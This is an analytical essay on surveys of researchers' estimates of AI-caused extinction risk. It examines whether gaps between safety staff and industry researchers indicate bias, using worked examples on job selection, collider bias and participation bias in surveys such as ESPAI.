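
The median answer to Bensinger's second question was three times the median in Clarke and colleagues' survey, even though the surveys took place less than a year apart and drew on several of the same organisations. Clarke and colleagues also counted disasters from war and deliberate misuse, so we might have expected their median to be higher. Part of the difference may come from MIRI staff, who made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey but only 1 of 43 in the earlier one. They can't account for all of it, because the median among Bensinger's respondents from other named employers was still 26%.

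The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger let people write any probability, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger pointed out that such a list could make low answers seem normal.

### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

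The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the estimates lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Nobody gave less than 5%, the median in ESPAI 2023.

The question did not mention AI, so the answers could include deaths from nuclear war or a pandemic. Attendees also disagreed about the meaning of disempowerment. One would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

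Short timelines may explain some of the worry. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The sooner such systems arrive, the more time there is for a disaster before 2100. But the correlation between attendees' timelines and their risk estimates was only −0.25, so people who agreed about when AGI would arrive could still disagree widely about the danger.

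The organisers note that these people had chosen to work on existential risk. One critic objected that the invitations also favoured people from a particular part of the field, and that some attendees had read memos by its leading members before answering. The organisers replied that the memos probably had less influence than the critic suggested, since many people seemed to have answered early. They did not publish answers by employer, so readers can't separate the answers of safety organisations' staff from those of any attendees who worked elsewhere.

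### Comparing safety staff with ESPAI respondents

The surveys of safety staff gave higher medians than the general wording in ESPAI, but the size of the difference varies a great deal.

| Survey | Date | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, second question | May 2021 | Future worth drastically less because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
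| ESPAI, general wording | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 16% |
| Summit | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The median from Clarke and colleagues is five points above ESPAI's median for the general wording and equal to its median for the loss-of-control wording. Bensinger's median is 25 points above ESPAI's for the general wording. Both results come from safety staff, so citing only one can make the employer gap look small or very large.

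We can see the problem by splitting the difference between the summit and ESPAI into two parts. Let *x* be the median that ESPAI's population of researchers would have given in February 2026 if they had answered the summit's question. Then

25 − 5 = (25 − *x*) + (*x* − 5)

The first part, 25 − *x*, is the gap between the two groups of people, and the second is the effect of changing the wording and the year. The groups differ by 15 points if *x* is 10, but by only 5 if *x* is 20. Nobody has measured *x*, and even the direction of the wording's effect is hard to guess, because including every cause of extinction should raise the estimates while limiting the question to extinction by 2100 should lower them.

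Recruitment can also produce high estimates among people who do not work on AI safety. The self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a modified ESPAI question with a median in the 40–60% range, well above the summit's 25%. Question wording and interest in the subject can therefore create differences that look like an effect of employment.

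A better comparison would put ESPAI's questions to safety staff and other researchers in the same month. Fifty people in each group would be enough to detect a gap like the 18 points between the summit survey's mean and ESPAI's. Answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of about 23 or 24 points, so the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' means would be about nine points either way. The harder task would be recruiting enough safety staff from each part of the field, including MIRI, university centres and company safety teams, to report their answers separately.

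## Why a gap between employers does not measure bias

Suppose safety staff and industry researchers answered the same survey, and their mean risk estimates were 30% and 10%. A critic of AI companies could blame the researchers' salaries for the low figure, and a critic of safety organisations could blame those organisations' donors for the high one. The 20-point gap is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

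The reasoning goes as follows:

1. All the evidence that the groups hold between them justifies some risk estimate, the warranted probability, or R.
2. Each group's average differs from R by some error, and incentives are only one possible source of error.
3. A survey measures the averages, but nobody knows R.
4. Subtracting one average from the other removes R, so the gap equals the difference between the two groups' errors.
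5. Many different pairs of errors have the same difference.

Nobody can therefore work out from the gap alone how biased either group is, or whether incentives have affected anyone's estimate at all.

### Splitting an average into R and errors

We can write a group's average estimate as

average = R + *K* + *I* + *M*

Here *K* is the error from knowledge that the group lacks or misjudges. *I* is the incentive effect, the part of the estimate due to money, career or loyalty. *M* is the measurement error, which includes framing effects and participation bias. Each can be positive or negative. If safety staff are group 1 and industry researchers are group 2, then

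gap = (*K*₁ − *K*₂) + (*I*₁ − *I*₂) + (*M*₁ − *M*₂)

The two critics are arguing about *I*. Even if both groups had the same knowledge and the survey were perfect, the gap would equal the difference between *I*₁ and *I*₂, which doesn't determine either value. A gap of 20 points could mean that incentives raise safety staff's estimates by 20 points, lower industry researchers' estimates by 20, or shift each group's estimates by 10 in those directions.

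R cancels only when both groups answer the same question at about the same time. The 2026 summit survey and ESPAI used different questions in different years, so a gap between their results also includes the difference between two values of R.

Differences in knowledge can produce a gap without any bias. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes forecasters who use the same probability model and are all calibrated, so the events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. They still disagree because they have different information.

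Two people can give different probabilities for the same event even if both are calibrated and neither has a motive to mislead. Suppose 20 of a region's 100 bridges need repair. One engineer knows only that total and gives every bridge a 20% chance of needing repair. Another knows that 18 of the 50 old bridges and 2 of the 50 new ones need repair, and so gives each old bridge a 36% chance and each new one 4%. Both engineers are calibrated, but their estimates differ by 16 percentage points on every bridge. Their averages over all 100 bridges are equal, but a question about human extinction is about a single event, like a question about one bridge.

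### Three possible values of R

The table shows how far each group in the example would be from three possible values of R.

| R | Industry researchers (10%) | Safety staff (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Correct | 20 points too high |
| 20% | 10 points too low | 10 points too high |
| 30% | 20 points too low | Correct |

The true risk, R, could also lie outside the range between the two averages. Both groups overestimate the risk if R is 2% and underestimate it if R is 45%, but the gap between their averages is 20 points in every case.

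Knowing R would not settle whether the estimates are biased either. If R were 10%, safety staff's estimates might be too high because their funders expect them to worry, or because they have studied arguments for danger more closely than the practical obstacles to building dangerous systems. The industry average would be correct, but it could still contain two errors that cancel out, such as an incentive effect of −5 percentage points and a knowledge error of +5.

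The midpoint, 20%, is correct only if the two groups err by the same amount in opposite directions. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a work on combining forecasts, recommends removing any bias from the forecasts before combining them, but that is hard to do here because nobody knows how much bias to remove.

We cannot learn R by waiting, because survival is compatible with any value below 100% and extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts. Track records on other questions may not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the usual scoring rules barely penalize a forecaster who habitually overestimates very rare events. This matters most if R is well below 1%, since a habit of giving 30% to events with a 10% chance would show up much sooner.

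### Equal averages

A gap of zero could mean that neither group is biased, that both are biased by the same amount, or that different errors cancel. The equal medians for industry and academia in ESPAI 2023 therefore do not prove that industry researchers are unbiased, even if the two groups' full sets of answers were also alike.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a bias that the two groups could share. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Someone who considers AI that powerful may also find it easier to imagine a catastrophe. This would raise estimates in companies and universities alike, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it. A shared error could also lower estimates, for instance if researchers in both groups want their field to have a good reputation.

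### Job selection and the effect of the job

Errors can also arise at different times. Some exist before people start a job, because people with different views choose, or are chosen by, different employers. The job itself may create others. To separate the two, let *y* be the average estimate that today's safety staff would give if they had all gone into industry instead. Then

gap = 30 − 10 = (30 − *y*) + (*y* − 10)

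The first part, 30 − *y*, is the effect of the job on the people who hold it. The second part, *y* − 10, is job selection, the difference that would remain if everybody worked in industry. Job selection accounts for 15 of the 20 points if *y* is 25, but only 2 if *y* is 12. No survey can measure *y*, because it depends on careers that these people never had.

*Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, uses an imaginary example to show that a simple comparison can mislead. A doctor knows how long each of ten cancer patients would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and always chooses the better treatment. Surgery adds an average of 4.4 years to the lives of the patients who have it. But they live for 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients for 7.4, so surgery looks slightly harmful. With chemotherapy, the surgery patients would have lived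 for only 2.6 years on average, 4.8 years less than the other group. The observed gap of −0.4 years is the sum of the 4.4-year effect and the −4.8-year selection difference.

For the same reason, an employer gap could have the opposite sign from the effect of working in industry. If companies hire very optimistic people and the work then makes them more worried, industry researchers could still give lower risk estimates than other researchers. An observer would wrongly conclude that working in industry reduces concern.

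Random assignment would remove the effect of job selection. Suppose 200 graduates agreed to be assigned by coin toss to either an AI company or a safety organisation. The two groups would start with similar views, so if the gap between them two years later was too large to be chance, it would be due to the job.

But the job changes both what people know and what they stand to gain. After two years, the company recruits might have used unreleased systems and own shares in the company. The safety recruits would have spent those years studying how AI could go wrong, paid by funders who share that concern. An 8-point gap in the experiment might come entirely from knowledge or entirely from incentives. It might also combine a 15-point effect of one with a 7-point effect of the other in the opposite direction.

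Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses. According to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, studies of real cases show that forensic experts tend to be partial, but cannot explain why because they are not true experiments. Lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, or working for one side may change an expert's judgment. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how an expert's judgment could change without deliberate dishonesty, as the expert starts to feel part of a team and then gives more weight to evidence that suits the team's position.

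An experimenter could test for allegiance by giving every expert the same case file and randomly assigning each one to a side. The experts would have the same information, so a systematic difference between the sides would be a sign of allegiance. This is much harder to do for AI employers, because some of the relevant evidence is available only to their employees.

### A comparison from economics

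Economists have studied a similar gap between employers in their own field, with far better data. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of the effects of quantitative easing (QE), in which central banks buy bonds and other assets to stimulate the economy. For a QE programme worth 1% of GDP, studies with central bank authors found an average peak gain in output of 0.28%, compared with 0.11% in studies without them. Central bankers who study QE are evaluating their own employers' policy, which is an obvious reason to suspect bias.

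Fabo and colleagues also looked at incentives by tracing the authors' careers. Central bankers who reported larger effects of QE on output tended to get better jobs afterwards. A reported effect one standard deviation larger went with a rise of about half a rank on a six-point scale. At Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders had criticised QE, researchers reported smaller effects on output than academics did, although only two papers contributed to that result.

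Even so, Fabo and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whose findings are closer to the truth. People who believe in government intervention may choose to work at central banks, central bankers may know more about QE, and academic research may be biased towards finding no effect. The career records and the Bundesbank papers are much more direct evidence about incentives than the gap is, but they still did not settle whose findings are more accurate.

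The gap may also depend on the statistical method. *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (Weale and Wieladek, 2023) repeated the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme results. The difference in peak output was 0.16 percentage points with the standard method and 0.06 with a comparison of medians, and chance could easily explain the smaller figure. Most of the other differences between central bankers and academics also lost statistical significance, though the career finding remained significant. With so few studies, these results don't prove that the two groups agree. Weale and Wieladek had themselves published one of the 54 studies while working at the Bank of England, so anyone who infers bias from a person's employer would have to discount their reanalysis too.

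### Adjusting for familiarity or hours of thought

Researchers often adjust for differences between groups. Fabo and colleagues, for example, found that the QE gap persisted after they adjusted for the kind of economic model each study used. An analyst of AI surveys might similarly compare safety staff and industry researchers who are equally familiar with safety concepts, or who have spent the same number of hours thinking about AI risk. If the gap remained, it might seem to be due to incentives.

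Adjusting for hours of thought and familiarity with safety terms can mislead, because the job may cause both. Safety researchers in Field's survey knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" better than the other groups did, and some had probably learned them at work. If that knowledge also changed their risk estimates, adjusting for it would remove part of the effect of the job. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for variables that come after the treatment "almost always a bad idea".

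Such an adjustment can make an effect look smaller, but it can also exaggerate the effect or reverse its direction, as Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null*. They simulated the effect of education on breast cancer in Western Europe, where education reduces smoking and smoking increases the risk of cancer. Without adjustment, the risk was 2 percentage points higher among women with more education. After adjustment for smoking, the difference was 13 points, because the adjustment removed the benefit of smoking less.

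A job in AI could work the same way. Suppose working at a company lowers a researcher's risk estimate by 8 points through incentives but raises it by 6 points through what the researcher learns there. The total effect is −2 points. Adjusting perfectly for knowledge would give −8 points, which is the correct incentive effect but four times the total effect.

An analyst trying to isolate the effect of incentives might therefore want to hold knowledge constant. But familiarity with a few terms is a crude measure of knowledge, and adjusting for it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of them worried, who put the risk at 30%, and half calmer, who put it at 10%. Neither the job nor familiarity affects these estimates. Everyone at the safety organisation learns a certain technical term at work, but in industry only the worried half look it up.

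| | Safety staff | Industry researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate of all 100 people | 20% | 20% |
| People who know the term | 100 | 50 |
| Mean estimate of people who know the term | 20% | 30% |

The true gap is zero, but among people who know the term, industry researchers appear 10 points more worried because the comparison is between ordinary safety staff and an unusually worried half of industry. Statisticians call this collider bias. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) notes that adjusting for a variable on the path from cause to effect can introduce it.

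It would be better to record how familiar people were with the subject before they took the job. The job could not have caused that knowledge, so adjusting for it would help remove the effect of who takes which job. Field and ESPAI asked about familiarity or prior thought at the time of the survey, when many respondents had already spent years in their jobs.

### What a gap does prove

A gap does prove that somebody is wrong. If two groups answer the same question, the average of at least one group differs from R by at least half the gap. In the example, suppose both averages were within 9 points of R. They could then be at most 18 points apart, but they are 20 points apart, so at least one must be off by 10 points or more. For averages *a* and *b*, the general rule is

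larger of |*a* − R| and |*b* − R| ≥ |*a* − *b*| / 2

At least one group's average is off by more than half the gap unless R is exactly halfway between the two averages, in which case both are off by half the gap.

The rule does not show which group is wrong or why. The error can include measurement error, so a confusing question or an unrepresentative sample could distort a group's average even if its members have sensible beliefs. When two groups have equal averages, half the gap is zero, so the rule does not show whether either group is wrong.

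The same reasoning applies to individuals. If one ESPAI respondent answers 5% and another answers 19%, at least one of them is 7 points or more from R. Colleagues at the same company or university can disagree by this much, so a large disagreement about AI risk is not necessarily due to a difference in employer.

### Whether a one-off event has a warranted probability

Some people would deny that R exists. Human extinction can happen only once, and on one view, a probability is the frequency of an outcome in a long series of similar events. The mathematician Richard von Mises held this view and thought that even a single person's probability of death had no meaning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*).

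Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities of extinction from AI as guesses, because there is no record of similar events and no reliable theory to base them on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones.

R, however, is an evidential probability rather than a frequency, meaning that it measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Detectives can ask how strongly the evidence points to a suspect even though the crime happened only once. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities for such events in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast rose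 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. The example shows that evidence can make a single event more or less likely, though human extinction, unlike war, has no precedent.

Philosophers also disagree about whether evidence always supports exactly one number. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, defend the view that the same evidence can sometimes justify different beliefs, for instance when two people differ in how much they value a simple explanation over a powerful one. If this is true of AI risk, R is a range, not a single number.

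The half-the-gap rule is weaker when a range of estimates is reasonable. If any estimate from 10% to 30% is reasonable, both groups in the example could be right. If the reasonable range is 15% to 23%, the industry researchers' estimate is 5 points below it and the safety staff's is 7 points above it. In general, when the gap between the groups is wider than the range, at least one group's estimate is outside the range by at least half the difference between the gap and the range's width. Here that is half of 20 − 8, or 6 points.

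If R does not exist, nobody can overestimate or underestimate it, so critics who allege bias cannot define bias as an error relative to R. They could instead define it as how much a person's answer would change if the person's incentives disappeared. The gap does not measure that change either, because it compares different people in different jobs rather than the same people with and without an incentive.

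### How strongly a gap supports a charge of bias

A gap can be evidence of bias without measuring it. If bias makes a gap more likely, finding one should make us more confident that bias exists, but we still have to work out how much more confident.

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that incentives have biased at least one group. We expect industry researchers to give lower estimates than safety staff with probability 0.8 if there is bias and 0.6 if there is none. After the survey finds such a gap, Bayes' rule gives

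P(bias given the gap) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

Finding a gap raises the probability of bias from 50% to only 57%. With the same figures, finding no gap would lower it to 33%, so the absence of a gap would be stronger evidence against bias than a gap is for it. This would not hold if the two groups were likely to share a bias, because a shared bias often leaves no gap.

The evidence is weaker still if bias could push the gap in either direction. Companies may want to reassure customers, which would lower their researchers' estimates, but they may also want their products to seem very powerful, which could raise them. If this second motive reduces the probability of seeing the gap under bias from 0.8 to 0.7, the probability of bias rises only to 54%, and at 0.6 the gap is no evidence of bias.

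The gap also does little to show which group is biased. Suppose we start with a 25% probability that only industry is biased, 25% that only safety staff are, and 50% that neither is. If the gap would appear with probability 0.8 under either bias and 0.6 under neither, then observing it raises each of the first two probabilities to about 29%, so the two critics' explanations remain equally likely.

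These results depend most on the figure of 0.6, the probability of a gap without bias. If that probability were 0.1, finding a gap would raise the probability of bias from 50% to 89%. But companies and safety organisations attract different people and give them access to different information, so a figure as low as 0.1 would be hard to defend.

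## Selection into jobs and into surveys

Risk estimates can differ between employers because people with different views take different jobs, and because of who chooses to answer the survey. If everybody answered, participation bias would disappear, but the differences due to job selection would remain.

### How job selection alone creates a gap

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 200 put the risk at 30% and 800 put it at 3%, so the average is 8.4%. Safety organisations then hire 45 of the worried researchers and 5 of the calmer ones. The averages become

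safety staff = (45 × 30 + 5 × 3) / 50 = 27.3%

everyone else = (155 × 30 + 795 × 3) / 950 = 7.4%

In this example, the gap is about 20 points even though nobody has changed their mind. The real gap, between the mean of the 2026 summit survey and ESPAI's mean for the general wording, is slightly smaller, at 18 points. Job selection alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the real one, but the example doesn't show that it did.

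The size of the gap depends on how strongly hiring favours worried people. In the example, safety organisations hire 22.5% of the worried researchers and 0.6% of the calmer ones, a ratio of 36 to 1. The table compares this with cases where hiring favours worried people less strongly.

| Worried and calmer researchers hired | Ratio of hiring rates | Safety staff | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
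| 45 and 5 | 36 to 1 | 27.3% | 7.4% | 19.9 points |
| 25 and 25 | 4 to 1 | 16.5% | 8.0% | 8.5 points |
| 10 and 40 | 1 to 1 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0 points |

A high ratio is plausible for safety organisations. Some people would devote a career to preventing a disaster they consider 3% likely, but an estimate of 30% is a much stronger reason to do so.

Almost all of the gap comes from how far safety staff's estimates are above the field's average. Safety organisations hire so few people that everyone else's average falls by only one percentage point, from 8.4% to 7.4%. Industry researchers can therefore be almost as worried as the field as a whole, even if the gap between them and safety staff is large.

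### Why people join and leave frontier companies

Job selection could raise or lower risk estimates at frontier companies. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% might refuse to help build the technology, or might join a company's safety team to make it less dangerous. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares suggest in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that career selection could lower the estimates of AI researchers in general, but they don't test the idea.

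Much of the public evidence consists of individual cases. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Because he left, any later survey of Anthropic's staff would exclude one very worried researcher.

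Departures like this can hide an effect of the job. Suppose 100 researchers join a company and all of them put the risk at 5%. Then 20 of them raise their estimates to 30% because of what they learn there, so the average rises to 10%. If 15 of those 20 resign, the average among the remaining 85 is 6.5%. The work raised the recruits' average estimate by 5 points, but a survey of current staff would find an average only 1.5 points higher than the original 5%.

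Other worried researchers stay at frontier companies. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that figure "ridiculously high". But people choose whether to speak to the press or sign open letters such as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), so these cases can't show how often worried staff leave or stay.

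To measure job selection, a survey would have to ask people for their risk estimates when they apply for jobs and again a few years later, including those who left or were turned down. The difference between the groups' first answers would be due to job selection, and the survey could then compare later changes in each person's answers across employers.

### Who answered the Expert Survey

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, industry researchers were less likely to respond than academics. The survey team found this by comparing public data on random samples of respondents and non-respondents. They also compared the two groups by gender, region, citations and the year people started their doctorates.

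Grace and colleagues report that the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. The 61% is not a response rate. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, for example, about 18% of respondents did.

We can use the ratio to estimate the response rate among industry researchers. Overall, 15% of people responded, so the odds of a response were 15 to 85, or 0.18. The odds for industry researchers were 0.61 times as high, or 0.11, which corresponds to a response rate of just under 10%. The appendix describes some of its other ratios as comparisons with the overall response rate, but reading this one that way gives a similar result.

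| Group | Reported ratio | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contacted | | 15% |
| Industry researchers | 61% | 9–10% |
| Women | 66% | 10% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10–11% |
| People in Asia | 84% | 13% |

The academics' response rate depends on how many of the people contacted worked in industry. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, the academics' rate was about 17%, or 1.8 times the industry rate. If very few did, the ratio would be closer to 1.5. The abstract describes most groups as responding at similar rates, which understates the difference by employer.

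A low response rate in industry doesn't distort the industry median if the researchers who responded were typical of those who didn't. It would mainly give industry too little weight in the results for the whole field, which would hardly change the median risk estimate, since both groups had a median of 5%.

Some other differences in response rates may have lowered the survey's estimates. People in Asia, for example, were less likely to respond, and respondents with degrees from Asia gave higher extinction estimates. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample, so their low response rate could not have changed the overall results much.

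These checks compare characteristics that the team could find in public records. They can't show whether more worried academics were more likely to respond than less worried ones of the same age, region and reputation. Testing that would require knowing what the non-respondents think.

### How far participation bias could move the results

Without any assumptions about non-respondents, the survey says very little about everyone it invited. Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more, and *q* the corresponding share of non-respondents. Then

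share of everyone invited = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

For the 100-year wording of the extinction question, *r* is 0.15 and *p* is 0.41. The share is 6% if no non-respondent would have given 10% or more (*q* = 0) and 91% if all of them would have (*q* = 1). The range is 85 points wide because 85% of the people contacted didn't respond. For industry researchers alone, whose response rate was about 10%, it would be about 90 points wide.

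Neither extreme is believable. The true share could be 6% only if none of the roughly 15,700 non-respondents would have given an answer of 10% or more. It is more useful to ask how much more likely concerned people were to respond.

Paul Christiano did this in an online discussion of the results. Christiano is not neutral about AI risk: in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. But anyone can check his reasoning about the survey. If concerned people are *k* times as likely to respond as others, then

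true share = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the survey team invites 1,000 people and 150 respond, of whom 60 (40%) are concerned. If *k* is 1.5, response rates of 19.5% for concerned people and 13% for others would produce these numbers. The 1,000 people would then include about 308 who are concerned (60 / 0.195) and 692 who are not (90 / 0.13), so the true share of concerned people would be about 31%.

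Christiano (2024) took 1.5 as a plausible size for the effect because the largest differences he saw between demographic groups, such as academia and industry or junior and senior authors, were about that size. The bias could also go the other way. If unconcerned people were 1.5 times as likely to respond, and 40% of respondents were concerned, the true share would be 50%.

He thought a threefold effect, which would reduce 40% to 18%, was implausibly large. The invitation described the survey as about progress in AI, so people's views on risk were only indirectly connected to their decision to take part. He also argued that if such a weak connection could double response rates, many other traits should have equally large effects, and one decision can't have that many strong, separate causes.

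In the 2023 survey, 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. The next table applies several assumptions to these two results. "Concerned" means giving an answer at or above the column's threshold.

| Assumption | Share giving at least 10% | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
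| Respondents are typical | 41% | 58% |
| The 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing were all unconcerned | 35% | 49% |
| Respondents with a particular interest in the subject (10.3%) were all concerned, and we remove them | 34% | 53% |
| A tenth of non-respondents stayed away because they were unconcerned, and the rest were typical | 38% | 53% |
| Concerned people were 1.5 times as likely to respond | 32% | 48% |
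| Concerned people were 3 times as likely to respond | 19% | 31% |
| No assumption about non-respondents | 6–91% | 9–94% |

The finding that a substantial minority of researchers are worried holds in every row of the table except the last. The claim that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster is less robust. It would be false if concerned people were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as others, which is a smaller difference than the one between academics and industry researchers. The median would then be below 5%, though perhaps not by much, since 48% of researchers would still give 5% or more at a ratio of 1.5.

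### Effects on the employer gap

Participation bias changes a comparison between employers mainly when concern affects one group's response rate more than the other's. Suppose 30% of both industry researchers and academics are concerned about AI risk. If concern doesn't affect whether academics respond, but concerned industry researchers are 1.5 times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones, the survey will show that 30% of academics and 39% of industry researchers are concerned. The same process could hide a real gap of 9 points if academics were the more concerned group.

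If concern affects response rates equally in both groups, the measured gap is much more accurate. For example, if concerned researchers in each group are 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, true shares of 20% and 30% would appear as 27% and 39%. Both figures are too high, but the gap of 12 points is close to the true gap of 10.

Nobody knows whether concern about AI affected the decision to respond to ESPAI equally in the two groups. Industry researchers may have had less free time or less use for the $50 payment, which would lower their response rate without making the respondents unusual. Some may have avoided a survey about the future of their employer's products. The 61% ratio is compatible with both explanations.

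### The critics' objections

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes several researchers who declined to take part in the survey, or regretted taking part, because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading them. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who already expect a catastrophe, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built.

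Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, which he thought drew attention away from more urgent problems. Unlike Dietterich's, his answers are in the data. He objects to the questions and the use of the results, not to who responded.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that junior people were more likely to respond because they get less e-mail. Consistent with her suspicion, people with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to take part.

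The under-representation of highly cited researchers probably had little effect on the risk estimates. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those with at least 20 years in their field. If long-serving researchers were also under-represented, a more balanced sample would be somewhat less worried.

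Mitchell also noted that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this coverage problem, because people who aren't invited can't respond. Researchers at such conferences might worry more about discrimination or surveillance than about extinction, but their risk estimates could be higher or lower than those of the people invited.

Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Funders could influence which questions a survey asks, but this would affect industry and academic respondents alike. The objection therefore applies more to the survey's overall estimates than to its comparison of employers.

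### Grace's replies

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the main criticisms in a post that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025. She accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, since some wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations, but argues that there were too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, and most safety researchers would presumably have chosen that answer. As the table shows, even if everyone in this group had given at least 5%, more than half of the remaining respondents would also have done so.

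Her best argument is that the median was also 5% among people who had discussed the subject a few times at most. People with so little interest in AI risk are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because of it. This makes it hard to attribute the median to enthusiasts, but the argument is weaker for the high mean, which depends on a minority of very high estimates.

Grace also considered whether people recognised the survey's organisers. In 2022 she tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and MIRI, and some with no logo. The response rates were all about 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment. Even equal response rates wouldn't rule out bias, because a MIRI logo could attract some worried people and put off a similar number of sceptics.

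People who dropped out partway are a smaller problem. Grace calculates that even if the least concerned 5% of respondents left before the end, and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, the median estimate would still be 5%. Bias from the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing is harder to rule out. They could see at most three pages without answering, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many may have left before reaching it.

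The 2024 round asked people who didn't want to take part to give their reasons. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as advocacy for slowing AI. Grace takes this as a hint that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, although two out of 12 is 17%. A sample of 12 from tens of thousands of people is too small to support either figure.

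The 2024 round had fewer respondents, 1,580 according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. If the team invited at least 20,000 people, the response rate was no more than 8%. Non-respondents' views would then matter even more than in 2023.

Grace acknowledges that the team could do more to measure participation bias, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and comparing their answers with everyone else's. If the higher payment brought in many more people but the risk estimates stayed the same, bias would be less of a worry. In 2024, a critic in the discussion reproduced in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* had suggested something similar, inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. The critic hoped this would also reduce costs. Paying 2,778 people $50 each costs about $139,000, so the smaller survey would be cheaper only if fewer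 than 35% of the sample responded, though a response rate well above that would be worth the extra money.

The team sent at least four reminders, so an easier check would be to compare people who responded immediately with those who responded only after several messages. Late respondents may resemble non-respondents more closely than early ones do. If estimates fell with each reminder, and fell faster in industry than in academia, participation bias would probably be affecting the employer gap.

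### A self-selected audience at Harvard

The high estimates at the Harvard event, held in March 2026, came from people who had chosen to hear a talk about extinction. Soares, the president of MIRI, based the talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The organisers publicised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

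The audience's median risk estimate was already in the 40–60% range before Soares spoke. Self-selection can't explain the whole difference from ESPAI, partly because the audience was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This question allows a cleaner comparison because other polls had used exactly the same wording. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. Two years of AI progress and differences in age may explain some of the gap of about 53 points between the audience and the undergraduates, but people who had chosen to hear about extinction were likely to agree more often anyway.

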